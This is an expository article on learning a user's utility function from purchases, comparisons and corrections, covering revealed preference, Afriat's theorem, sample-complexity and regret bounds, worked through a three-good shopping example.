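# Learning a user's preferences from their choices: passive observation, active queries and sample complexity

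## What is learned, from which choices, and how success is measured

Preference learning tries to infer what a person values from what they choose. Economists have studied this problem in shoppers' purchases since Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference in the 1940s. Computer scientists now face it in language models, kidney exchanges and recommendation systems, all mentioned in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024), where designers fit a numerical model of preferences to people's choices between pairs of options. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts from the expense of the human preference labels that developers use to align large language models. Shoppers, too, will answer only a limited number of questions. Much of the theory therefore concerns how many choices a system has to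 observe.

The user is the person whose preferences are being inferred (writers on delegation say "principal"), and the learner is the system that infers them. A menu is the set of options the user can choose from on one occasion. In passive learning, the learner observes how the user responds to prices, menus or pairs of options that it did not select. In active learning, the learner selects the prices, menus, pairs or proposals, and each choice situation it selects is a query.

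### One user, three goods

For example, a user might buy coffee, bread and fruit, and value a full unit of each at 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18 respectively. The learner does not know these values.

The learner might watch a purchase. Suppose coffee costs 4, bread 2 and fruit 1, the shop sells at most one unit of each, and the user has 3 to spend. The user buys the bread and the fruit, worth 0.48 together, because 3 would buy only three quarters of a unit of coffee, worth 0.39. The learner sees the prices, the budget and a basket without coffee, even though coffee is the good this user values most. A purchase is evidence of value relative to price. Coffee costs twice as much as bread and four times as much as fruit, so the basket shows that coffee is worth at most twice as much as bread and at most four times as much as fruit.

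The learner might instead ask for a comparison, a choice between two options. Suppose it offers the user either a unit of coffee or a unit each of bread and fruit. The user picks the coffee, which is worth 0.52 to them, over the bread and fruit, which are worth 0.48 together. From this choice, the learner knows that the user values a unit of coffee more than a unit each of bread and fruit combined.

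The learner might also propose something and wait for a correction. Say the user can have any two of the three goods, and the learner proposes bread and fruit. The user hands back coffee and fruit, which is an improvement (0.70 against 0.48), though coffee and bread would have been better still (0.82). A correction here is an option that is better than the proposal but not necessarily the best. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gives the example of someone who gets a recommendation for one film, browses, and rents another. The person preferred the second film to the first, but there may have been better ones they never came across.

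*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all such behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which may be explicit or implicit. In a comparison, the learner supplies both options. In a purchase, the prices and the budget determine the options. With the rented film, the learner has to guess which films the person looked at, and guessing wrong leads to a wrong conclusion about what the person prefers.

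### Utility functions, weights and scale

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the user prefers. The user above has a linear one:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of coffee, bread and fruit, and w = (0.52, 0.30, 0.18) is the vector of weights. With d goods the sum has d terms. The x's can also describe things other than goods. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider the choice of a kidney recipient, where the features might be a candidate's age or whether the candidate has dependents, and the weights are the importance that a person attaches to each. Linearity is a strong assumption because it rules out two common patterns in shopping: a second loaf matters less than the first, and some goods are worth having only together.

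Multiplying the weights by a hundred, to (52, 30, 18), makes every basket worth a hundred times as much but keeps the baskets in the same order, so at any prices and budget the user buys exactly what they bought before. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) note this for purchases in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the choice between such functions as a choice of units. Adding a constant to every option's utility makes no difference either, since the user gets the constant whatever they pick. No amount of data can distinguish between these functions, so authors choose one by convention, usually by requiring the weights to sum to one. The learner still has to find the ratios, for instance that coffee is worth about 1.7 times as much as bread. Even the ratios depend on the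 assumption that utility is linear, because squaring every basket's utility would also preserve the user's ranking and only that assumption rules it out.

### Three goals that can come apart

A learner can aim to predict the user's next choice. Ge and colleagues score this as the probability that the learned and true utility functions favour different options in a new pair. A learner can also aim to recover the weights, in which case the score is a distance between the estimated and true weight vectors. Summing the absolute differences gives a number between 0 and 2. Finally, a learner can aim to propose options with high utility, and the score is how much utility the user loses by getting the proposal instead of the best option available.

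These sound like three descriptions of the same achievement. They are not, and the three goods are enough to show it.

Suppose the learner estimates the weights as (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). These are badly off, by 0.56 in total. But whole units of the three goods make only eight different baskets, counting the empty one, and the estimate ranks all 28 pairs of them as the user does. A learner that deals only in whole units will therefore make perfect predictions and proposals. At the prices from the purchase above, however, the error would lead the learner to spend the whole budget on three quarters of a unit of coffee, leaving the user 0.09 worse off.

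Now suppose the learner's estimate is (0.49, 0.32, 0.19), which is off by only 0.06. This estimate gives coffee 0.49 and bread and fruit together 0.51, so the learner wrongly predicts that the user will choose the bread and fruit. If the user faces this choice every day, the learner is wrong every day. Each mistake loses the user only 0.04 in value, so the user hardly notices.

The estimate (0.52, 0.05, 0.43) is more worrying. If the learner's data consist entirely of choices between coffee and one other good, the estimate fits them all, because the user always chooses coffee. But when the shop runs out of coffee and the learner has to propose either bread or fruit, it proposes fruit, at a loss of 0.12 each time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure in reinforcement learning, where the utility function is called a reward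 function. A learned reward function can have low error on the data and still lead to large losses, mainly because optimising it takes the system into situations unlike those in the data.

Flanigan and Si measured the gap between the goals in simulation. Each decision offered five candidates with five features, and the learner chose its own questions and tried to learn 40 randomly drawn weight vectors in turn. The simulated people answered well enough on clear questions. When they were torn or indifferent, they fell back on a habit: tossing a coin, going by their single most important feature, or favouring the candidate most like themselves. The learner had no information about these habits. The error in its learned weights was 14 to 24% of the largest possible error, but its decisions were close to the best available. On average they lost 0.5% of the typical gap between the best and the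 worst candidate with the coin-tossers, 1.1% with those who went by one feature and 2.6% with those who favoured candidates like themselves. In the worst single decision, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39% of the largest gap, respectively. How good the learner's proposals are therefore depends on whether one measures the ordinary case or the rare bad one. It did better with the coin-tossers than with the one-feature people on average, but worse in the worst case.

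A learner can make good proposals without recovering the weights, and Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that trying to recover them often wastes questions. Many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour, and some weights matter only for a small share of the options, so a learner that tries to learn every weight equally well will ask questions whose answers don't change what it does. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, add that a learner who sees only best options cannot learn the parts of the weight vector that never affect which option is best. By the general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity is harmless when all the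 utility functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended use.

The case for recovering weights comes from that last condition, that one has to know how the estimate will be used. The estimate (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) was harmless for whole units but harmful once prices came in, and accurate weights would have served in both cases. Flanigan and Si also prove that a small enough error in the weights keeps the loss from proposals small. A small loss does not guarantee a small error in the weights, as that estimate illustrates. Someone who wants to read the weights as a statement of what the user finds important also needs the weights themselves.

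### Counting the observations

The usual standard for success is "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it ends up with a utility function whose error is at most ε, where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If the goal is prediction, setting ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 means that at least 99 times in 100, the learner will finish with a utility function that mispredicts no more than one new choice in 20. The δ is needed because a sample can happen to be uninformative. For example, if the user faced nearly the same prices every week, no method could learn much.

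Sample complexity is the smallest number of observations that meets this standard for every utility function in the class under study (such as linear ones) and every distribution of choice situations. The standard covers only new choices that come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is why the learner that had never seen a menu without coffee met it and still proposed the wrong thing.

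When the learner selects the situations, the number of queries it needs is called the query complexity. The situations are no longer drawn at random, so the learner can't get an unlucky sample and the success criterion can be stricter. Balcan and colleagues require the learner to identify the true utility function exactly within a given number of queries, which is possible because they assume the weights have a limited number of digits. For instance, if the learner knows that our user's weights are whole hundredths that sum to one, it has to rule out all but one of 5,151 possible vectors. Ge and colleagues make no such assumption for pairs the learner chooses, and require weights within a distance ε of the true ones. If the user sometimes answers wrongly, the criterion must again allow a probability δ of failure.

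The version space is the set of utility functions still consistent with every answer. For three goods whose weights sum to one, Ge and colleagues draw it as a triangle, with each corner representing a user who cares about only one good. Each comparison divides the triangle with a straight line, and the learner keeps the side that fits the user's answer. The user's choice of coffee over bread and fruit together removes every vector that gives coffee less than half the weight, which is three quarters of the area. The purchase alone removes about 43%. Together, the two choices leave less than 1%, a sliver in which the weight of coffee is between 0.50 and 0.57. The correction from bread and fruit to coffee and fruit then adds nothing, because it shows only that the user prefers coffee to bread, which is already true of every vector in the sliver. How much the learner gains from a choice depends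 on what it already knew, and this is the main argument for letting it pick its questions.

### Regret

Proposals need a running score. In each round the user loses the difference between the best option on the menu and the learner's proposal, and regret is the sum of these losses over T rounds:

R(T) = Σ [u(best option in round t) − u(proposal in round t)], for t = 1, …, T

If the learner uses the earlier menu of any two goods and proposes bread and fruit, then coffee and fruit, then coffee and bread, the user's utility falls short of the best pair's by 0.34, 0.12 and 0. The regret after three rounds is the sum, 0.46. Sakaue (2026) uses this sum in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, while Shivaswamy and Joachims divide it by T to get the average regret, here about 0.15.

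Regret is stricter than the Valiant standard in two ways. It counts every poor proposal the learner makes, whereas the Valiant standard measures only the quality of the learner's final utility function. It also doesn't require menus to come from a fixed distribution. In Sakaue's setting, each new menu may depend on everything that has happened so far, as if an opponent were choosing it.

The learner cannot compute its own regret, because users reveal which options they choose but not the utilities. Only someone who already knows the true weights can compute it. Regret also depends on the scale of the weights. If we had written them as (52, 30, 18), the same three proposals would have produced a regret of 46. Interpreting a regret figure therefore requires a convention about scale. Sakaue requires the weight vector and every option vector to have length at most one, while Flanigan and Si divide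 by the gap between the best and the worst option.

### When the user makes mistakes

So far the user has always picked the better option. Real people slip, most often when two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of picking option a over option b a logistic function of the utility difference:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

The number β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows mistakes become rarer. Flanigan and Si use β = 10 in their simulations. With that value, our user picks coffee (0.52) over bread and fruit (0.48) with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. About 40% of the answers are therefore wrong, and a learner that cut its version space on a wrong answer would permanently discard the true weights. Jeon and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to keep every candidate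 and use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that make the answer likely. Because users make mistakes, researchers must also decide what counts as a correct prediction. Ge and colleagues count a prediction as correct when it matches the option that is truly better for the user, even if the user would have chosen the other one.

Mistakes of this kind can help show how strongly a user prefers one option. A user who never errs picks coffee every time, whether it leads by 0.04 or by 0.40. If a Bradley–Terry user picks it 60% of the time, we can infer the size of the lead, since only β(u(a) − u(b)) ≈ 0.4 produces that frequency. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference requires knowing the exact form of the noise and having enough answers to know the frequencies. It still doesn't fully recover the lost scale, because doubling all the weights and halving β would produce the same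 answers.

### The protocols

Studies of preference learning differ in who selects the situation, what the user returns and what goal the learner is scored on. In both Shivaswamy and Joachims's setting and Sakaue's, the learner proposes something and the user responds, but the proposal affects the response only in the first, where the user starts from the proposal and improves on it. In Sakaue's setting, the user returns the best available option whatever the learner recommended (ties aside), so the recommendation changes the learner's score for the round but gives it no extra information.

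| Protocol | Who selects the situation | What the user returns | Goal scored | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching purchases | Prices and budgets come from a distribution outside the learner's control | The best affordable basket | Predicting purchases | Balcan and colleagues |
| Setting prices | The learner sets prices and budget | The best affordable basket | Recovering the weights exactly | Balcan and colleagues |
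| Comparing given pairs | Pairs come from a distribution outside the learner's control | One of the two options, possibly by mistake | Predicting comparisons; recovering the weights | Ge and colleagues |
| Comparing chosen pairs | The learner picks each pair | One of the two options, possibly by mistake | Recovering the weights; quality of later decisions | Ge and colleagues; Flanigan and Si |
| Proposal and correction | The occasion comes from outside; the learner picks the proposal | A better option, perhaps not the best | Average regret | Shivaswamy and Joachims |
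| Recommendation from a new menu | The menu comes from outside and may depend on past rounds | The best option on the menu | Regret | Sakaue; Oki and Sakaue |

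## Fitting a utility function to purchases already made

Samuelson proposed that a shopper who buys one basket of goods shows a preference for it over every other basket they could have afforded. Economists first used this idea to ask whether any utility function could account for a record of purchases, a question Sydney Afriat settled in 1967. But a function that accounts for past purchases can be useless for predicting the next one, and much of the later work is about what a learner must assume for its predictions to be trustworthy.

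Suppose a user values a unit of coffee, bread and fruit at 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18, and shops on two days at a store that sells them at most one unit of each per day. On day one the prices are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.6. Bread gives the most value per unit of money (1.0, against 0.87 for coffee and 0.6 for fruit), so the user buys a full unit of bread and spends the other 0.3 on half a unit of coffee. On day two the prices are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.12, and the budget is 0.5. Fruit now gives 1.5 per unit of money, coffee 1.3 and bread 1.0, so the user buys a full unit of fruit and 0.95 of a unit of coffee. The learner sees the prices, the budgets and the baskets, which are (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.95, 0, 1) in the order coffee, bread, fruit.

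### Afriat's theorem

On day t, the user buys basket q_t at prices p_t. A basket q would cost p_t·q at those prices. If q_s was affordable that day, meaning p_t·q_s ≤ p_t·q_t, economists call q_t "directly revealed preferred" to q_s. These relations can form chains, from q_t to q_s to q_r and so on. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictory loops by requiring that if a chain leads from q_t to q_s, q_t was not strictly cheaper than q_s on day s.

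In the example, the first basket would have cost 0.5 on day two, exactly the budget, so the user likes the second basket at least as much as the first. The second basket would have cost 0.87 on day one, well over the budget of 0.6, so there is no loop and the purchases pass.

Afriat's theorem, in the form that Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives it, is that the following are equivalent:

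- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t positive, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t (p_t·q_s − p_t·q_t) for every pair of days.
- There is a continuous, monotone, concave utility function under which every purchase was the best affordable one.

A monotone utility function never decreases when the user gets more of a good. Concavity implies, among other things, that a second loaf is worth no more than the first. The theorem has to exclude trivial utility functions, because one that gives every basket the same number would explain any purchases. It's enough to require that near every basket there is another that the user would strictly prefer. If any function of this kind explains the purchases, a monotone, concave one does too. A finite record of purchases therefore can never show whether the user's real utility function is concave.

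The numbers in the second condition lead directly to a utility function. We can read u_t as the utility of the basket from day t and λ_t as the utility of a little more money on that day. Then define

U(q) = the minimum over all days t of u_t + λ_t (p_t·q − p_t·q_t)

This is one of the piecewise linear functions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). Any basket the user could have afforded on day t costs no more than q_t, so the expression for day t is at most u_t for that basket, and the minimum can't be higher. The inequalities ensure that the function equals u_t at q_t, so no basket the user could have afforded that day has higher utility than q_t.

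For the two days in the example, we can set both λ's to 1 and u₁ to 0.6, and then any u₂ between 0.6 and 0.87 satisfies the inequalities. With u₂ = 0.7 the function is

U(x) = min(0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃, 0.2 + 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.12x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are again the amounts of coffee, bread and fruit. The coefficients are just the prices on the two days. This should make us suspicious, since the shop set the prices and they have nothing to do with what the user likes.

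### Why a perfect fit can predict nothing

On day three, coffee costs 0.5, bread 0.6 and fruit 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. The user buys a whole unit of coffee, worth 0.52, as the function above predicts. If we set u₂ to 0.8 instead of 0.7, the function explains the first two days equally well but predicts that the user will buy 0.6 of a unit of coffee and all the fruit. As Andrews notes, many utility functions can fit the same finite set of purchases.

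When there are many goods, a good fit is very weak evidence that the user has stable preferences. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) ask what share of the possible ways of spending a series of budgets would satisfy GARP. They simulated prices that vary as much as those in scanner data from 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, the share passes 90% at nine goods and 95% at eleven. With fifty purchases, it still reaches 95% by twenty goods. With that many goods, a shopper who divided each budget at random would almost always look like someone maximising a utility function.

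A contradiction needs a loop, and every loop includes a basket that was affordable when prices, averaged over the goods, were higher than on the day the user bought it. This can happen only if the basket leans heavily towards the goods whose prices rose least or fell. When there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly over all of them, so such baskets, and therefore contradictions, are rare.

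More data doesn't solve the prediction problem either. Suppose coffee and bread always cost 1 each, the shop no longer limits quantities, and the user spends their whole budget each week, which is 1.00 in the first week, 1.01 in the second, 1.02 in the third and so on. A basket from a week with a larger budget is never affordable in a week with a smaller one, so no loop can arise, whatever the user buys. They could buy only coffee in the first week, only bread in the second and only coffee again in the third. By Afriat's theorem, each such sequence fits some monotone, concave utility function. A learner that allows all these functions therefore can't predict how the user will divide the next budget, even after observing a hundred weeks of purchases.

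Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra first treated revealed preference as a problem of statistical learning in 2006. They proved that if a utility function is assumed only to be monotone and concave, no algorithm, even with unlimited computing time, can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases for every distribution of prices and budgets. As Zadimoghaddam and Roth explain in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012), this follows because the class of such functions has an infinite fat-shattering dimension. That dimension is roughly the largest number of situations in which a class of functions can produce every pattern of high and low outcomes, with a fixed gap between high and low.

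The learner therefore has to assume something more. Beigman and Vohra also showed that a limit on how much purchases can jump is enough. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, work with a version of this assumption in which a small change in prices or income changes the basket by at most L times as much. They show that the number of purchases needed is at most of the order of

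(1/ε²) × [(L/ε)^(d+1) ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

where ε is the average distance between the predicted and the actual basket. The number of goods d is in the exponent. With ten goods, halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by more than 8,000. The learner also has to know L, which Gauthier and colleagues admit may be hard to find out in practice.

The linear user in the example doesn't satisfy this assumption. If the price of fruit on day three drops from 0.18 to 0.17, the user goes from buying no fruit to buying a whole unit. Zadimoghaddam and Roth instead let purchases jump but restricted the shape of the utility function.

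### Bounding the ratios of weights

A user with linear utility buys goods in order of value per unit of money. They buy all of the best good, then all of the next best, until the money runs out, so at most one good is partly bought. If the basket contains more of good i than of good j, good i must give at least as much value per unit of money, so wᵢ/pᵢ ≥ wⱼ/pⱼ. Rearranging gives wᵢ/wⱼ ≥ pᵢ/pⱼ, so each purchase bounds the ratio of two goods' weights from below by the ratio of their prices.

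The all-pairs procedure of Zadimoghaddam and Roth keeps a lower and an upper bound on the weight ratio wᵢ/wⱼ for every pair of goods, starting from zero and infinity. After each purchase, it checks every pair. If the user bought more of i than of j, it raises the lower bound to the price ratio pᵢ/pⱼ, unless the bound is already higher. If the user bought more of j, it lowers the upper bound to pᵢ/pⱼ, unless the bound is already lower. If the user bought equal amounts, it leaves both bounds unchanged. To predict a new purchase, it takes any weights that respect all the bounds and computes the basket they imply.

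On day one the user bought more bread than coffee and more coffee than fruit, and on day two the order was reversed.

| Ratio of weights | After day one | After day two | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to bread | at most 2 | 1.33 to 2 | 1.73 |
| Coffee to fruit | at least 2 | 2 to 3.33 | 2.89 |
| Bread to fruit | at least 1 | 1 to 2.5 | 1.67 |

Two purchases have already given all three intervals a lower and an upper bound. On day three, coffee costs 0.83 times as much as bread, which is below the lower bound of 1.33, so the user must prefer to spend on coffee. Bread costs three times as much as fruit, which is above the upper bound of 2.5, so the user must prefer to spend on fruit, and bread comes last. But coffee costs 2.5 times as much as fruit, which is between the bounds of 2 and 3.33, so the two purchases don't determine whether the user will buy a whole unit of coffee or all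 the fruit and 0.6 of a unit of coffee. If the learner predicts the second basket, it will be wrong, although that basket would be worth only 0.028 less to the user.

When the learner sees the user buy only coffee, it raises the lower bound to 2.5. It learns only from undecided days, so a learner that set the prices itself would try to create them. A passive learner has to wait for them, and it also sees uninformative days, such as those when the budget is large enough to buy everything.

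How long does it have to wait? Zadimoghaddam and Roth use one number for both the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure, so that ε = δ. For each pair of goods they mark off a narrow band of price ratios on each side of the true ratio of weights. They choose each band so that a day with a price ratio inside it, and with unequal amounts of the two goods in the basket, has a probability of about ε/d². Once the learner has seen such a day in every band, its intervals lie inside the bands. It can then fail only on a new day that falls into one of them, and with about d² pairs these small probabilities add up to roughly ε. The chance of missing a given band m times in a row is at most (1 − ε/d²)^m, and this becomes small enough when m is about

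d² ln(d²/δ) / ε

With ten goods, ε = δ = 0.05 and the unknown constant set to one, this comes to about 15,200 purchases, which would take 292 years at one shopping trip a week. The square of d comes from the proof, which divides the allowed error among all the pairs and then requires enough purchases to observe events as rare as a single pair's share. Zadimoghaddam and Roth showed only that the number must grow at least in proportion to d, and they left the gap open.

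### Treating baskets as labels

Balcan and colleagues closed the gap two years later by treating the task as multi-class classification, in which a learner predicts which of many labels fits an input. Here the input is a set of prices and a budget, and the label is the basket the user buys. There are infinitely many affordable baskets, but a linear user can always find a best one among those that cost exactly the budget and contain at most one partly bought good. (If the user can afford everything, they buy everything.) Balcan and colleagues call these baskets admissible. The user picks the admissible basket with the highest w·x, so each weight vector is a rule for choosing labels, and the learner can use existing theory about such rules.

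On day one there were four admissible baskets: a unit of coffee, half a unit of coffee with the bread, half a unit of coffee with the fruit, and the bread with the fruit. The user picked the second. From the three rejected baskets, the learner infers that bread is worth more than half a unit of coffee, that bread is worth more than fruit, and that half a unit of coffee is worth more than fruit. The all-pairs procedure found the same bounds, so the new method learns no more from a purchase. It improves on that procedure in how it picks one weight vector from those that fit, and in a better count of how many purchases that choice needs.

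The method is a support vector machine. It finds the shortest vector w for which w·(basket bought) exceeds w·(any other admissible basket) by at least 1, for every purchase in the data. The direction of this w satisfies the inequalities by the widest margin. Even if there are a huge number of admissible baskets, the computer needs to check only the second-best one for each purchase. Balcan and colleagues show how to find it in time proportional to d, by moving money from one good to another.

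For the two purchases in the example, the answer is w = (35, 18.5, 16.5), or (0.50, 0.26, 0.24) when rescaled to sum to one. The total error against the true weights is 0.11. These weights still give the wrong prediction on day three, because they make coffee worth only 2.1 times as much as fruit.

Three inequalities determine this vector: two from day one and one from day two. The learner could throw the others away and get the same answer. In general, about d of the purchases are enough to reconstruct the learner's whole hypothesis, however many it has seen. This is called a compression scheme, and it explains why the learner needs fewer purchases. Suppose a hypothesis built from d purchases correctly predicts all the remaining ones. If its true error were above ε, it would get through m − d fresh purchases without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−d). The learner might have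 built its hypothesis from any d of the m purchases, so we multiply by the number of ways to choose them. The product falls below δ once m is of the order of

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For ten goods and the same ε and δ, this is about 660 purchases, compared with 15,200 before. The older proof shows that 15,200 purchases are enough for the all-pairs procedure, but nobody has shown that it needs that many. The proof for the new method assumes that ties between best baskets have probability zero, as they do when prices and budgets vary continuously.

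No method can do much better in the worst case. Balcan and colleagues construct d − 1 situations, all with a budget of 1. In each, the first good and one other good cost 1, and everything else costs 10. The user buys one of the two cheap goods, and their choice in one situation has no bearing on their choices in the others. A learner that hasn't seen a situation can only guess. If most of these situations are rare, it takes a long time to see enough of them. The resulting lower bound is on the order of (d − 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε, or about 240 purchases in our case. The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants and a factor of ln(1/ε).

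At one trip a week, 660 purchases still take more than twelve years. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of prices, including the difficult one used in the lower bound, and a learner may need far less time if the shop's prices vary a lot. But a bound this large is of little use when the learner has only one user's weekly shopping to learn from.

### Utility functions that aren't linear

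The same trick works whenever we can rewrite the utility function as a sum of unknown weights times known quantities. Suppose the user values the first half of a loaf more than the second half. The learner can treat the two halves as separate goods with separate weights, provided it knows in advance where the value drops. With k such pieces per good, there are kd weights to learn, and the bound grows by about a factor of k.

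Economists often use the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

u(x) = (w₁x₁^ρ + … + w_d x_d^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The utility function is linear when ρ = 1. As ρ falls, the goods become worse substitutes for each other, and for ρ ≤ 0 a basket missing even one good with a positive weight has zero utility. If the learner knows ρ, it can replace each amount x with x^ρ and learn the d weights with the same bound as for a linear user. The method doesn't cover a learner that only observes purchases and doesn't know ρ.

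Leontief functions are at the far end. They describe a user who wants goods in fixed proportions, such as two slices of bread with every slice of cheese. One purchase shows those proportions, which are all the learner needs. More complicated tastes thus aren't always harder to learn from purchases. The difficulty depends on how much of the utility function a single basket reveals, and the basket of a user with linear utility reveals only the order in which they bought things.

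Zadimoghaddam and Roth had already extended their procedure to users whose utility is a sum of smooth concave functions, one for each good. They divide the range of each good into k steps and keep bounds on the ratios of the functions' slopes at all these points. The predicted basket is only approximately right, and k must increase with the curvature of the functions and the accuracy required.

The table gives the bounds for ten goods with ε = δ = 0.05, constants set to one, and k = 10 where it applies. The figures are useful for comparing how the bounds grow, not for forecasting how many purchases a real learner would need.

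| Utility function | Order of the bound | Purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all pairs | d² ln(d²/δ)/ε, with ε = δ | 15,200 | Zadimoghaddam and Roth |
| Linear, support vector machine | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 660 | Balcan and colleagues |
| k straight pieces per good, lengths known | (kd ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 6,100 | Balcan and colleagues |
| Sum of smooth concave functions | d²(k+2)² ln(d²(k+2)²/δ)/δ | 3.6 million | Zadimoghaddam and Roth |
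| CES, ρ known | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 660 | Balcan and colleagues |
| Leontief | constant | 1 | Balcan and colleagues |

The bounds of Balcan and colleagues also hold when shops give quantity discounts or sell only whole items, although the computation may then take too long to be practical. In *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, Zhang and Conitzer study another departure from linear utility, a buyer who wants at most a fixed number of goods and, within that limit, values a bundle at the sum of its goods' values. They cover both passive learning and the case where the learner sets the prices.

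### Purchases that don't fit, and a user who says more

Suppose the user has a guest who loves fruit. Coffee costs 1.5 times as much as fruit that day, and the user buys fruit and no coffee. The all-pairs procedure sets the upper bound on the ratio of coffee to fruit to 1.5, below the lower bound of 2. No weights satisfy both bounds, so the procedure fails after one unusual purchase, and later data cannot fix it.

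Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider the agnostic setting, in which the learner doesn't assume that any linear function fits every purchase. If the best linear function mispredicts a share η of purchases, the learner must find one that mispredicts at most η + ε. Their bound on the number of purchases needed is of the order of d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten goods and ε = 0.05, it comes to more than 21,000 purchases, over thirty times as many as before. More are needed because a single mistake no longer rules a function out, so the learner has to measure error rates precisely enough to tell a slightly better function from a slightly worse one.

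The guarantee is also weak when no linear function predicts the user's purchases well. If guests account for 2% of purchases, the learner will be wrong at most 7% of the time. But if the user's utility function isn't linear, and the best linear function mispredicts 30% of their purchases, a learner that is wrong 35% of the time still satisfies the guarantee.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth tried to reduce the number of purchases needed by getting more information from each one. In their variant, the learner proposes a basket, and the user accepts it if its value is within ε of the best. Otherwise the user names every pair of goods in which one gives clearly more value per unit of money than the other. The learner uses these replies to shrink its version space, and bases each proposal on a vector drawn at random from what remains. If many vectors in the space would lead to bad proposals, the learner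 will probably draw one soon, and the user's reply will eliminate every vector that would have led to a bad proposal on that occasion. The learner stops when a whole batch of proposals hardly shrinks the space.

The number of occasions it needs grows only slightly faster than d, which in 2012 was an improvement on d². But the bound also contains a factor of 1/δ³, where δ now limits both the share of poor proposals after training and the probability of failure. With constants set to one, ten goods and prices that differ by a factor of at most ten, the bound is about 7.6 million occasions. It drops below the all-pairs bound only at around twenty thousand goods. Balcan and colleagues later got linear growth from ordinary purchases, so the extra replies no longer improve the bound, and few shoppers would be willing to give them.

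### Training a forecaster on invented shoppers

A recent approach replaces the strict assumption about the utility function with a large number of examples. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) took Chronos-2, Amazon's general time-series forecasting model, and trained it further on 50,000 simulated shoppers, with a fifth of them held back for validation. Each shopper faced fifty budgets with three goods. For each budget, a program drew a random basket that spent all the money and kept it only if the shopper's history still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains each shopper's choices, but the program never had to specify one.

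A further test used data from 154 real people in an experiment where each divided a budget of 100 among three assets. Given each person's first 35 choices and the later prices, the model had to predict the later choices. The extra training reduced the average distance between predicted and actual baskets from 20.5 to 14.1 for the next choice and from 16.8 to 13.9 over the next ten. Baskets drawn at random from the budget were about 30 away from the actual ones. Predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people, although only 20 of the 154 satisfied GARP over all fifty choices.

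This doesn't contradict Beigman and Vohra. They showed that no learner can succeed for every user and every distribution of prices, while Aguiar and Kashaev only needed to do well on average, for real people and prices that varied a lot. It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from GARP. The original model's training data probably included few series in which spending always adds up to a fixed budget, and the model would also have learned that pattern from simulated shoppers who chose at random. Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model only with the original one and with random baskets, so we can't separate the effect of GARP from the effect of the fixed budget. They also don't compare it with a fitted linear or CES utility function, which would show whether a simple model makes better use of 35 purchases.

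### Prices that hardly move, and prices that change

Suppose the prices in the earlier example, 4 for coffee, 2 for bread and 1 for fruit, never change, and the user always has 3 to spend. They buy bread and fruit every week, and after ten years the version space is as large as it was after the first week. A learner that chooses (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) will still predict every purchase correctly, so it succeeds by the Valiant standard.

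Then the shop halves the price of coffee. The user buys coffee and fruit, worth 0.70 to them. The learner still predicts bread and fruit, and if it does the shopping, the user gets 0.22 less value than from their own choice. Small price changes would have helped the learner very little. If coffee had cost between 1.9 and 2.1 times as much as bread, the upper bound on the ratio of coffee's weight to bread's would have settled near 1.9, and the learner would still have had no lower bound.

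Rare prices cause the same trouble even when they appear in the data. If coffee is discounted one week in thirty, a learner with an allowed error of 5% may get all of those weeks wrong, and the problem is likely to go unnoticed until the shop makes the discount permanent. None of the bounds covers such a change of distribution. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't test one either, because they gave their simulated shoppers the same kind of prices as in the experiment.

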